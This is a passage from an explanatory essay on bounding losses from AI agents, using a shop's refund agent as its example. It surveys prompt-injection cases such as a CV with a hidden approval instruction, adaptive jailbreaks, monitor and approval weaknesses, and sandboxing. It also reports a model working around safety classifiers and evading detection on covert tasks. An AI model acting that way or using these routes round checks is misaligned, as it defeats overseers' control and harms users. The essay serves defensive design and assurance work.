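- The new rule changes what happens at that step and the episode continues. The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

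If stopping an episode causes no further harm, then

P(harm under the new rule) = P(harm, no difference) + P(harm before a stop) + P(harm, episode continues differently)

A good log gives the first two terms, and only the third needs new evidence.

What counts as a good log depends on the change. In one of the researchers' examples, the monitor scores an episode's four steps at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate would stop anything above 0.94, so it would end the episode at the third step. That would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. A log that records only whether the episode caused harm doesn't show at which step the harm happened. In one experiment, a log with the timing of each harm allowed Zhao and colleagues to certify that a stopping gate would let harm through in at most 6.4% of episodes. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

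Other gates refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. Zhao and colleagues studied two such gates using a log of 7,200 episodes in which the agent carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The logged system never refused an action, so the log did not show how the agent reacts to a refusal. To find out, they restored saved copies of the sandbox from just before each action a gate would have blocked and ran the agent from there.

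| | Harm rate from the log alone | After partial reruns | In live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had set a ceiling of 25%, and they could not tell from the log alone whether either gate met it. Based on the reruns, they rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, and the live runs led to the same decisions. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach those decisions.

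The company needs fresh runs when the changed agent reaches a situation unlike any in the log, unless it can accept a range as wide as those in the first column. A new model is the extreme case. In one experiment, given the logged inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced all 99 episodes and the new model reproduced none, so the replay established nothing about the new model. The shop might need no new tests for a stricter rule for stopping refunds, but it could need a full set for a model update.

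The accuracy of reruns also depends on how closely the restored copies match the live system. Suppose 40% of episodes need a rerun, and differences between the restored sandbox and the live system could shift the harm rate in those episodes by up to 5 percentage points. The overall estimate could then be off by up to 2 points, and doing more reruns would not make it possible to reliably approve a gate whose harm rate is only 2 points below the ceiling.

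The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to learning about the change. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a gate, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than the replay had predicted. Their agents were not trying to evade oversight, and all used models from one family, so the close match between replay and live runs may not extend to other agents.

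### Failures that copies share

Suppose the owner creates the 3,000 tests by writing 300 requests and rewording each one ten ways. If the agent handles either all ten versions of a request correctly or none of them, the owner has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Running each of 300 requests ten times creates the same problem. A real agent's results on versions of the same request are usually partly correlated, so the right bound usually lies between 0.001 and 0.01.

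Testing many copies of the agent in parallel does not cause this problem, as long as each copy gets its own randomly drawn requests. The copies all have the same failure probability, which is what the owner wants to measure. Their shared weaknesses matter more after deployment. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and a product recall brings every shop the same unusual request on the same day. The agent has a 0.1% chance of mishandling it. If the copies fail independently, one shop on average pays out wrongly, and the chance that more than ten do is about one in 100 million. If the copies all succeed or fail together, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 shops pay out wrongly. The average is one shop in both cases, so measuring the failure rate on single requests doesn't show which case applies.

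Shared weaknesses also make it hard to predict how well one copy will check another. Suppose the shop has a second copy review every refund, and tests show that each copy alone gets one request in 100 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one request in 10,000. But the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 100, because testing each copy separately doesn't show whether they fail on the same requests.

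Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in a relay, in which one agent worked for up to seven steps and then a second copy took over. Both copies broke the rules in four times as many relays as would be expected if their failures were independent. Shared weaknesses in the model may explain only part of this overlap, because the copies also had the same task and workspace, and a risky task could have led both to break the rules. Testing a component alone can also overstate how often it fails in the full system. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace, but in only 11.5% of relays.

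### Attackers who choose the input

A fraudster doesn't draw requests from the operational profile. Suppose each attempt to trick the agent has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The shop needs 3,000 tests without a failure to bound the agent's failure probability at 0.001. If the agent just meets that bound, the same number of attempts gives a fraudster a 95% chance of beating it at least once.

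Real attackers can do better than this because they learn from failed attempts. Once they find a message that works, they can send it again, and the agent's chance of failing on the next request may be close to 100%. That message might never occur among honest requests, so the acceptance test could still be perfectly accurate about the shop's ordinary customers. The Miller–Rabin primality test doesn't have this weakness because its bound holds for every input, whereas the agent's bound is an average over a particular mix of requests.

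The best-known attack of this kind on language models is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model reads so that it acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the system to approve the CV for interview, and the system follows the instruction. The refund agent faces a similar risk from every message and receipt customers send.

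The December 2025 post compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page ends up running as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a user types as data. David C explains that language models have no such boundary between instructions and data. A developer's instructions and a stranger's text are both tokens from which the model predicts the next one, so there may never be a complete fix. David C recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with conventional software that restricts what the system can do, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

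Developers often test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, which can give badly misleading results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules). Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm they had beaten the defence and not just the scoring.

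A small bound from a list of known attacks therefore holds only for attackers who pick at random from that list. However, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take, so the 90% figure does not predict how often a typical fraudster would succeed.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in their developers' tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic described the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection,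 in which the injected instructions are in material the model reads through a tool.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate depended heavily on the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to generate the direct attacks. TechRepublic points out that these are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not probabilities of a breach in real use.

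The improvement is impressive, but more uncertainty remains than the headline numbers reflect. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people will try, blocking all 129 would only bound the attack success rate at 2.3%. Results can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that in tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

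Repeated attempts help an attacker, though less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. One likely reason for the gap is that attacks almost never work in some scenarios but succeed within a few attempts in others. A developer therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 attempts from the rate after one, and has to measure it.

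### Renewing the bound

Testing can continue after the agent goes into use. Suppose people at the shop grade a random sample of 100 real requests every day. If they find no failures in 30 days, the 3,000 graded requests give a new upper bound of 0.001 on the average failure rate over that month's requests.

Checking a sample of requests works well when the mix of requests changes slowly, because the sample changes with it. But a sudden change takes time to detect. When the careless courier raises the agent's failure probability to 0.0041, the shop will find the first failure in its sample after about two and a half days on average. The agent will have made about ten mistakes by then, since the shop checks only one request in ten. That might cost $400 if the mistakes are ordinary refunds, but far more if one of them is a payment of $100,000.

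Retesting works even better for updates if the shop controls when it switches versions. It can keep the old model running until the new one passes, so customers never use an untested version. The main drawback is having to run and grade another few thousand tests every couple of months.

A bad grader is harder to deal with, because repeating the test with the same grader repeats its mistakes. The owner needs evidence from another source, such as human regrading or customer complaints. Complaints will reveal many refunds the agent wrongly refused, but few customers will report refunds they should not have received.

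Monitoring also gives little advance warning of failures that copies of the agent share. If a rare event makes every copy fail at once, months of ordinary days without failures provide almost no evidence about that risk. Pooling reports from many shops could at least help the developer notice the shared failure sooner and switch the agent off.

Monitoring can find behaviour that is too rare for an acceptance test to catch. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a test of 3,000 cases would probably have missed them. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which the company considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

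A month without failures does not renew the bound against an attacker, because next month's attacks may be different. Monitoring can still make attacks harder. David C advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, since attackers will probably need several tries and the failed ones may expose them. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success and the shop blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, a fraudster has about a 1% chance per account and would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of at least one success. But a fraudster with access to the same general-purpose model can practise elsewhere, so the shop may see only the attempt that works.

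## What limiting consequences can bound: the size of the loss

The shop's owner can't know how often fraudsters will fool the refund agent, but can limit how much money they could get. Suppose the shop puts a small conventional program between the agent and the account. The program blocks any refund above $200, and any refund that would bring the day's total above $60,000. Legitimate refunds come to about $40,000 on an ordinary day, so the daily limit leaves room for busier days.

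This program is an enforcement layer, meaning ordinary software or hardware that stands between an AI system and the world and blocks actions outside set limits. As long as it works, the agent can't pay out more than $60,000 in a day, even if every decision it makes is wrong.

### A guarantee for every sequence of actions

Let a be any sequence of actions that an AI system might attempt, and let loss(a) be the total loss after the enforcement layer has blocked whatever falls outside its limits. A risk bound has the form

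for every sequence a, loss(a) ≤ L, provided the enforcement layer works.

An acceptance test supports a statement of a different form:

with 95% confidence, P(failure on a demand drawn from profile D) ≤ p.

| | Correctness bound from tests | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The chance of failure on one demand | The total loss |
| What it covers | The average over a stated mix of demands | Every sequence of actions |
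| Statistical confidence | Needed, usually 95% | Not needed |
| Cost of one failure | No limit | At most L |
| Number of failures | Limited on average | No limit |
| What can invalidate it | New kinds of request, attackers, model updates, bad graders | A fault in the enforcement layer, or a way around it |

The daily limit is easy to prove. Let s be the total paid so far today. When the agent proposes a refund of x dollars, the program pays only if x is positive and s + x is at most 60,000, and then adds x to s. Since s starts at zero and changes only when both checks pass, it never exceeds 60,000, however many refunds the agent proposes. Without the check that x is positive, a "refund" of −$50,000 would lower the recorded total and make room for another $50,000 of payments.

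This proof does not refer to the model, so the bound still holds if the failure rate is unknown or the model is updated. It also holds if an attacker controls the agent completely, because the attacker can only choose the sequence a, and the bound already covers the worst one. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* recommends this approach of limiting the impact of manipulation "even if it succeeds". It compares an AI agent to a human customer-service worker, whose powers an employer also has to limit because some customers will try to mislead the worker.

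The idea is much older than AI agents. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give three precedents. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. A nuclear reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost. Hardware memory protection keeps one program out of another's memory, whatever the first program does. None of these needs an estimate of how often the rest of the system fails.

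Moon and Varshney proved a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a small software framework through which AI agents act. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represented the AI as a procedure with no code that may return any action of the permitted type. The checker must confirm that the framework complies with a written policy whichever of these actions the procedure returns.

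Moon and Varshney rank such "universal" guarantees above ones that cover only an assumed distribution of inputs, and rank those above ones that cover only tested inputs. The ranking fairly reflects how many situations each guarantee covers, but universal guarantees usually cover a narrower property. This guarantee could show that no refund exceeds $200, but not that the customer deserved the refund, and Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness. They also assume that every action the agent takes on the outside world passes through the verified layer. The guarantee relies on that assumption, the written policy, and Dafny's checker and compiler, but it doesn't require trusting the AI model.

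People can easily believe in a limit that nothing enforces. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe software that sets limits on an agent's attempts and spending before the agent starts work. When they checked their own project, they found six cases of a declared limit that no code enforced.

### From a cap to a bound on losses

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand, and c the most that one failure can cost. If only failures cause losses, then

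expected loss per demand = p × (average loss when it fails) ≤ p × c

and the expected loss over n demands is at most n × p × c. This holds even if failures are correlated, because expected values add up regardless.

A second result doesn't involve p. If the system can take at most N actions before someone stops it, and no action can cost more than c, then

total loss ≤ N × c

The table applies both results to the shop, assuming a failure probability of 0.001, 1,000 requests a day and one payment per request.

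| Limits in force | Expected loss per day | Worst possible day |
|---|---|---|
| Only the account's limit of $100,000 per payment | up to $100,000 | $100 million |
| $200 per refund | up to $200 | $200,000 |
| $200 per refund and $60,000 per day | up to $200 | $60,000 |

The middle column depends on the failure probability, so it is only as reliable as the acceptance test. If a fraudster finds a message that always works, the $200 figure no longer applies, but the $60,000 figure still does.

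N has to count the actions the agent could take, which may be far more than it normally takes. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, points out that someone can split one refund into five smaller ones, and proposes that the enforcement layer treat them as a single exposure. If nothing limited the number of payments, an agent making ten a second could pay out $7.2 million in an hour even if no payment exceeded $200. The daily limit prevents this because it caps the total dollars paid. But it has to apply to all copies of the agent together. Otherwise two copies could check the remaining budget at the same moment and both spend it. Chen's design prevents this with one shared ledger that reserves the money before either copy can pay.

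Chen's own guarantee is weaker than a fixed cap because it covers actions whose losses are hard to predict, such as overwriting records in a database. The enforcement layer estimates the possible loss from each action and deducts it from a budget. Any estimate may be too low, so Chen guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed the total set aside. A refund doesn't need an estimate because the shop can't lose more than the amount it pays.

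A daily limit bounds the total loss only if there is also a limit on how many days the agent can run before someone stops it. The daily limit resets at midnight, so a fraudster could take $60,000 just before midnight and another $60,000 just after. If nobody checks on the agent between Friday evening and Monday morning, it can use up four daily limits, or $240,000. The program also has to check the limit before paying each refund to keep the day's total within it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that instead adds up an agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit. If the shop's program worked this way, the last refund could take the day's total to $60,200.

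For some tasks, N is known before the agent starts. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider workflows in which each step has a maximum number of attempts, and the agent may have to redo earlier steps after a late failure. If the whole workflow allows R such repairs, the number of attempts is at most (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' individual limits. With three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs, the maximum is (2 + 1) × (3 × 4) = 36 attempts, or $180 if no attempt can cost more than $5. The repair limit has to apply to the whole workflow, because if each step had its own, work could pass back and forth between two steps forever.

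Stopping a system after each failure can also make its failure rate less important. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers a fleet of aircraft that stays on the ground after every dangerous software failure while engineers try to fix the fault. If each attempt succeeds with probability p_fix, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. With F dangerous faults, and a probability p_acc that a failure leads to an accident,

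expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ F × p_acc / p_fix

The bound does not depend on the failure rate. In Bishop's example, there is one fault, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a fix and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, so the bound is 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the bound rises to 0.021 and does depend on the failure rate.

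This reasoning suits conventional software with a few faults that stay repaired once fixed. A language model may fail on an unknown number of different requests, and retraining it to handle one can make it worse at others, so nobody could credibly estimate F for the refund agent. The shop can still adopt the stopping rule, which limits N.

### Why testing can't rule out rare, enormous losses

Suppose a single failure of some other AI system could cost $1 billion, and the system passes three million tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure probability is at most one in a million. The expected loss could therefore still be

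0.000001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000 per demand

or $1 million a day at 1,000 demands a day. The true figure may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. Showing that the expected loss is at most $1 per demand would take about three billion clean tests. More generally, if one failure can cost M, showing that the expected loss is at most E takes about 3M/E clean tests. If there is no limit on M, no number of tests is enough. The tests also provide no evidence about severity, because a clean test contains no failures whose cost anyone could measure.

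In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated a customer-service agent that occasionally makes an irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000. Human reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they looked at, but even with the most review the simulation allowed, each session had about a 0.066% chance of an irreversible transfer getting through. A million sessions a year would produce about 660 such transfers. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the system has to make these transfers impossible, because limiting their probability gives little protection at this scale.

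Their simulation also shows why multiplying averages can be misleading. They estimate expected harm from the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far its effects reach. In 3% of sessions, an attacker increases all three at once. Multiplying their separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss is $1,775. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration, but the problem is general because the conditions that make an agent fail more often can also increase the loss from each failure. The bound p × c avoids this problem because c limits the loss in every session, including those under attack.

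### Expected loss and stressed loss

After adding its limits, the shop has two very different figures for one day: an expected loss of at most $200 and a worst case of $60,000. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system that keeps such figures apart. It starts from the formula

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

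Srivastava separates failure from harm because a control can stop a failure before it hurts anyone. In an invented example, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of its failures cause harm, and the average harm has a severity of 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. A separate program on the server then starts checking a limit. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but only 1% of those failures cause harm. The average severity rises to 70 units because the few harms that get past the check are the larger ones, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session.

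Stressed loss is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, such as the failure of a component that many parts of the system share. The company doesn't need to estimate the scenario's probability, only whether it could withstand the loss. R-BED requires at least one such scenario for any system with authority to act at scale, even if its expected loss is low. A third figure, tail loss, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Srivastava would report it only when there is enough evidence to estimate how losses are distributed.

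A control can reduce expected loss and leave stressed loss unchanged. Suppose the shop hires someone who can review 50 suspicious refunds a day. On an ordinary day the agent makes about one mistake, and if the reviewer catches nine in ten, the expected loss falls from $200 to $20. Then a fraudster finds a message that always gets a refund and sends it 1,000 times. The reviewer blocks 50 refunds, but 300 of the others are enough to use up the $60,000 limit.

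R-BED also requires evidence that a limit works before anyone relies on it. In Srivastava's worked example, which is also invented, testers force a refund agent to attempt 60 refunds above its limit, and the server blocks all of them. This shows only that at most 6% of such attempts would succeed. If the shop had only that much evidence for its own $200 limit, and each of the agent's mistakes were an attempt to pay $100,000, the expected loss could be as high as $6,000 a day. Reviewing the few lines of code that check the amount, or proving them correct, would give much stronger evidence than 60 tests.

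Srivastava describes R-BED as a specification that nobody has yet validated, so there is no evidence that companies using it make better decisions. The distinction between expected and stressed loss follows from the arithmetic, so it holds even without such evidence.

### The same limit in a thousand shops

A loss limit that one shop can afford may be far too high for 1,000 shops together. If they all use the same model and each has a daily limit of $60,000, they can lose $60 million in a day without any shop exceeding its limit.

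How likely that is depends on whether the agents fail together. Suppose each shop has a one in 1,000 chance per day of losing its full $60,000.

| Total loss for 1,000 shops | If they fail independently | If they all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average day | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% of days | about $270,000 | $6 million |
| Worst possible day | $60 million | $60 million |

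Adding shops spreads the risk only if they fail independently. With a million independent shops, the average loss per shop on the worst 1% of days would be close to the everyday average of $60. If all the shops fail together, it stays at $6,000, however many there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result, in which each agent's loss has one part specific to that agent and another from a shock common to all. As the number of agents grows, only the first part averages out. In their simulation, the reserve needed to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level was $2,245 for a single agent. With 256 agents, it fell to $153 per agent when the agents were independent, but only to $782 when they shared a model.

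Buying from different developers may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The part of each model's decisions not explained by the gap between price and true value was correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in this unexplained part. The experiment compared 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Models that make similar trading decisions also may not make similar mistakes about refunds.

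Insurers call it accumulation risk when one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges this risk from AI to be low or manageable so far, but expects it to grow quickly as companies depend more on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb one large loss but can't easily price many correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. Caps on individual contracts at least give the insurer a worst case. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes AI products whose sellers take on some of their customers' liability. One kind of model failure could bring claims on every contract at once, and only the cap in each contract would limit their size.

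The group's worst-case loss is the sum of the individual caps, so someone who can see all the shops, such as the developer, a payment company or an insurer, has to decide whether that sum is acceptable. A joint limit on payments isn't enough by itself, because it would have to be higher than the roughly $40 million of legitimate refunds that the 1,000 shops make each day. Limiting how many shops share a new risk can do more. If the developer gives a new version of the model to only 50 shops on the first day, a fault in it can cost at most $3 million that day.

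Separating the shops also helps if their agents exchange messages and one compromised agent can compromise others. Nagaraj and Lee analyse a large random network of agents. If each compromised agent compromises two others on average, a major outbreak reaches about 80% of the network, which for 1,000 shops would mean losses of up to $48 million in a day. Dividing the network into ten isolated groups reduces the maximum loss to $4.8 million if the outbreak starts in only one group. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group could still cause losses of $48 million.

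## How limits on consequences are enforced

The shop's payment program compares each refund with fixed limits and blocks any that would exceed them. Nothing the agent writes can change the result. The shop might also want to block refunds for false claims, but no simple comparison can identify those. A second AI model could read each request and block the suspicious ones, but it will sometimes be wrong.

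The payment program is a structural limit, a fixed rule that ordinary code applies to every action. The second model is a probabilistic interception, in which a model or a rule of thumb judges each action and has a failure rate of its own. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) uses this distinction to evaluate an enforcement layer for business software. The distinction matters because the two kinds of check need different evidence. Engineers can justify a structural limit by reviewing its code or proving it correct. A probabilistic check needs the same statistical testing as the agent, and the results are just as vulnerable to changed conditions and attackers.

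### Narrow permissions and typed actions

An agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have. One way to restrict its powers is to accept only typed actions from it, which are requests in a fixed format, such as refund(order number, amount). If a refund agent can only pay a refund, decline one or ask the customer a question, it can't delete the order database.

In Sohail and Haider's system, each type of action has a contract that lists its fields, who may use it, how to check the values, and which function of the business application carries it out. The system shows the model only the actions that the current user may perform. If a permission check crashes, the system hides that action from the model. The system checks permission again just before it carries out an action. The action then goes through the application's normal code, so the application's rules for human users also apply to the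 agent.

Typed actions limit the kinds of effect an agent can have, but they limit the size of an effect only if the contract also limits the values. Without a cap on the amount, refund(order number, amount) would still allow a payment of $100,000. The shop has to trust the contracts and the code that applies them, and make sure the agent has no other way to reach the account. Moon and Varshney warn that one very general action, such as "run any command", can undo the benefit of restricting the others.

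*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) also limits what an agent can do at any one time. In OpenParallax, an open-source agent built on this design, the model starts with a single tool, which loads other tools in groups. If the model is only summarising a document, it may load none, leaving an attacker nothing to misuse. A compromised agent could presumably load more groups itself. The limit is firmer for the sub-agents it delegates work to, because they receive a fixed set of tools and cannot add to it.

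### Spending and rate limits

Limits like the shop's $60,000 a day cap the amount spent or the number of actions in a period. Fokou leaves it to such limits to contain the harm from many individually acceptable actions, because a check on single actions would miss it. The shop has to trust the program that keeps the running total, and the agent must not be able to edit the total or reset the clock.

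The checks may need rate limits. OpenParallax uses a separate language model to evaluate some of the agent's actions, by default at most 100 a day. An attacker could use up this limit with borderline requests and then attempt something harmful. The checks that don't use the model therefore have to be good enough on their own.

### Isolation

Isolation limits which files, accounts and machines a failure can reach. OpenParallax splits an agent into a reasoning process and an engine, and the operating system keeps the two apart. The reasoning process runs the language model and can only propose actions. It cannot access files or run commands, and it can use the network only to contact the model's provider and the engine. The engine checks each proposed action and carries out the ones that pass.

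A misconfigured sandbox would remove this protection without anyone noticing, so the reasoning process tests the sandbox every time it starts. The process tries to write a file, read a known file, open a forbidden network connection and reach the engine's process directly. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

Isolation can also keep different customers' records apart. Sohail and Haider's application serves several companies, each with its own workspaces. It takes the current workspace from the page the user has open, never from the model's text, and checks it again on the server and in the database layer. If the model names the wrong workspace, it therefore can't change records there.

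Enforcing these limits relies on the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney note that engineers audit production sandboxes but do not formally verify them. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a program extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Fokou acknowledges that OpenParallax also depends entirely on its engine, so an attacker who compromised the engine would defeat every protection at once.

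### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, counters prompt injection by using a layer outside the model to separate instructions from data. It first fixes a plan based on the user's request, and an interpreter then carries it out while controlling where information may flow.

For the refund agent, the plan might be to look up the order, check it against the policy, and pay or decline. A customer's message can supply the order number and the complaint, but it can't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger. The design limits which steps the agent takes and where data can go, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a customer can still lie about a lamp being broken. The shop has to trust the interpreter, the rules on information flow and the original request.

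OpenParallax controls information flow with labels. When the agent reads a file of passwords, its engine labels the contents as sensitive, and the label stays with them through later steps. If the agent tries to include the passwords in a web request, the engine blocks the request. Reading a file, writing some text and sending a request can each look harmless, so a check that considered them separately might miss the leak. But the engine assigns labels by file location and recognisable patterns, so a secret that matches none of its rules gets no label.

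A fixed plan makes an agent somewhat less useful, because the agent can't change course when it learns something new. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) argues that CaMeL does not suit programming agents because they have to revise their plans when a test fails. The loss should be much smaller for refunds, which follow the same few steps nearly every time.

### Staging and rollback

Staging delays an action's final effect. If the shop held all refunds until the next morning, it could cancel any that staff found overnight to be fraudulent. Rollback restores the earlier state after the action. Before OpenParallax overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy, which the user can restore with a command.

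Both methods limit lasting damage if someone notices in time and the agent can't alter the saved copies. They don't limit how much an agent can attempt. By default, OpenParallax keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, so an agent that made more than 100 harmful changes before anyone looked could push the earliest copies out of storage.

Fokou points out that rollback can't undo effects outside the system, such as a sent email, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. Restoring a file also doesn't protect a secret that someone has already copied from it.

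### Human approval

Code can guarantee that every refund above $100 waits for a person's approval, but it can't guarantee that the person decides correctly. Approval is therefore a structural limit on what the system can do without a person, but only a probabilistic check on the actions a person reviews. Nagaraj and Lee assumed in their simulation that reviewers miss one harmful action in ten.

The design of approval requests affects how well they work. OpenParallax treats a request as refused if nobody answers within five minutes. It also limits how many requests it sends, because an attacker could flood the user with harmless ones until they start approving everything automatically. Sohail and Haider's system shows the user the exact actions it plans to take and lets them remove individual ones. It ties each approval to one conversation, so a "yes" in one chat can't release an action waiting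 in another.

Fokou tested the approval stage with 12 cases, but earlier checks dealt with eight of them and a script supplied the human's answers in the other four. The test shows that the engine acts on the answer it receives, but provides no evidence about how often real people would give the right one.

### Halting

Halting an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, an existing monitor for programming agents that kills the process responsible for an operation when a language model judges that operation harmful. In one attack, a tool described as checking a software patch also deleted a system file. AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion as harmful, but the file was already gone. In all, 24 of 340 attacks took full effect even though the monitor killed the process, and another 37 took partial effect.

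The loss before a halt is bounded by what the agent can do while the monitor is reaching a decision, so the monitor must be both accurate and fast. AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's own system, avoids this problem by intercepting system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening or deleting a file. The operating system waits for a decision before it carries out the call. In the same attack, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and the agent finished its task.

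### Testing structural and probabilistic limits together

Sohail and Haider tested their system in a deployed application for managing clients, tasks and invoices. They wrote 25 scenarios, many designed to provoke a particular failure. In one, a user asks the agent to update John's phone number when three clients are called John. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the model partly because it was less capable, which would make good results harder to credit to the model.

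Each scenario ran once with all protections on and once with three of them off: the permission filter, the checks on an action's fields, and the requirement for human confirmation. The application's own security checks stayed on in both runs.

| | All protections on | Three protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Permission filter stopped a forbidden action | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
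| Workspace isolation held | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| System asked which client the user meant | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Field check stopped an incomplete request | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Multi-step plan waited for confirmation | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The permission filter and workspace isolation are structural. Three successes in three trials would be very weak evidence on their own, since they are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Sohail and Haider argue that repeating these trials would be as pointless as rerunning a type checker, because code determines the outcome. That is reasonable as long as the code is right, but the assurance then comes from inspecting the code, and the trials mainly confirm that the protections were switched on.

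The check for ambiguous names is probabilistic, even though ordinary code performs part of it. The code searches for clients who match the model's search term and asks the user to choose if it finds several. But the model chooses the search term, and it can supply a client's identification number instead. A fixed rule is a structural limit only if the model can't control whether the rule applies.

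Both unsafe actions involved the wrong client. The agent added a note to one client's record and applied incorrect data to another's. The application's own checks could not catch these mistakes because the user had permission, the workspace was correct and the fields were valid. The checks did catch all three forbidden actions that got through while the permission filter was disabled.

The numbers are too small to show how much safer the full system is. If each of the two unsafe actions had been equally likely with the protections on or off, both would still have occurred with them off one time in four. The field check's results are also hard to interpret. Its designers class it as structural and say structural checks intercept every violation, but it stopped only two of four incomplete requests. They do not explain why it did not stop the other two, although neither led to an unsafe action.

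More surprisingly, the agent completed fewer tasks with fewer restrictions, partly because it lost the field check's useful error messages. When a user asked the agent to create a client without giving an email address or phone number, the check listed the missing fields and the agent asked for them. With the check off, the application reported only that it had failed to create the client, and the agent guessed values until its third attempt succeeded. The full system was slower, taking about 6 seconds per routine action compared with 4.5.

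### Proving that the enforcement layer works

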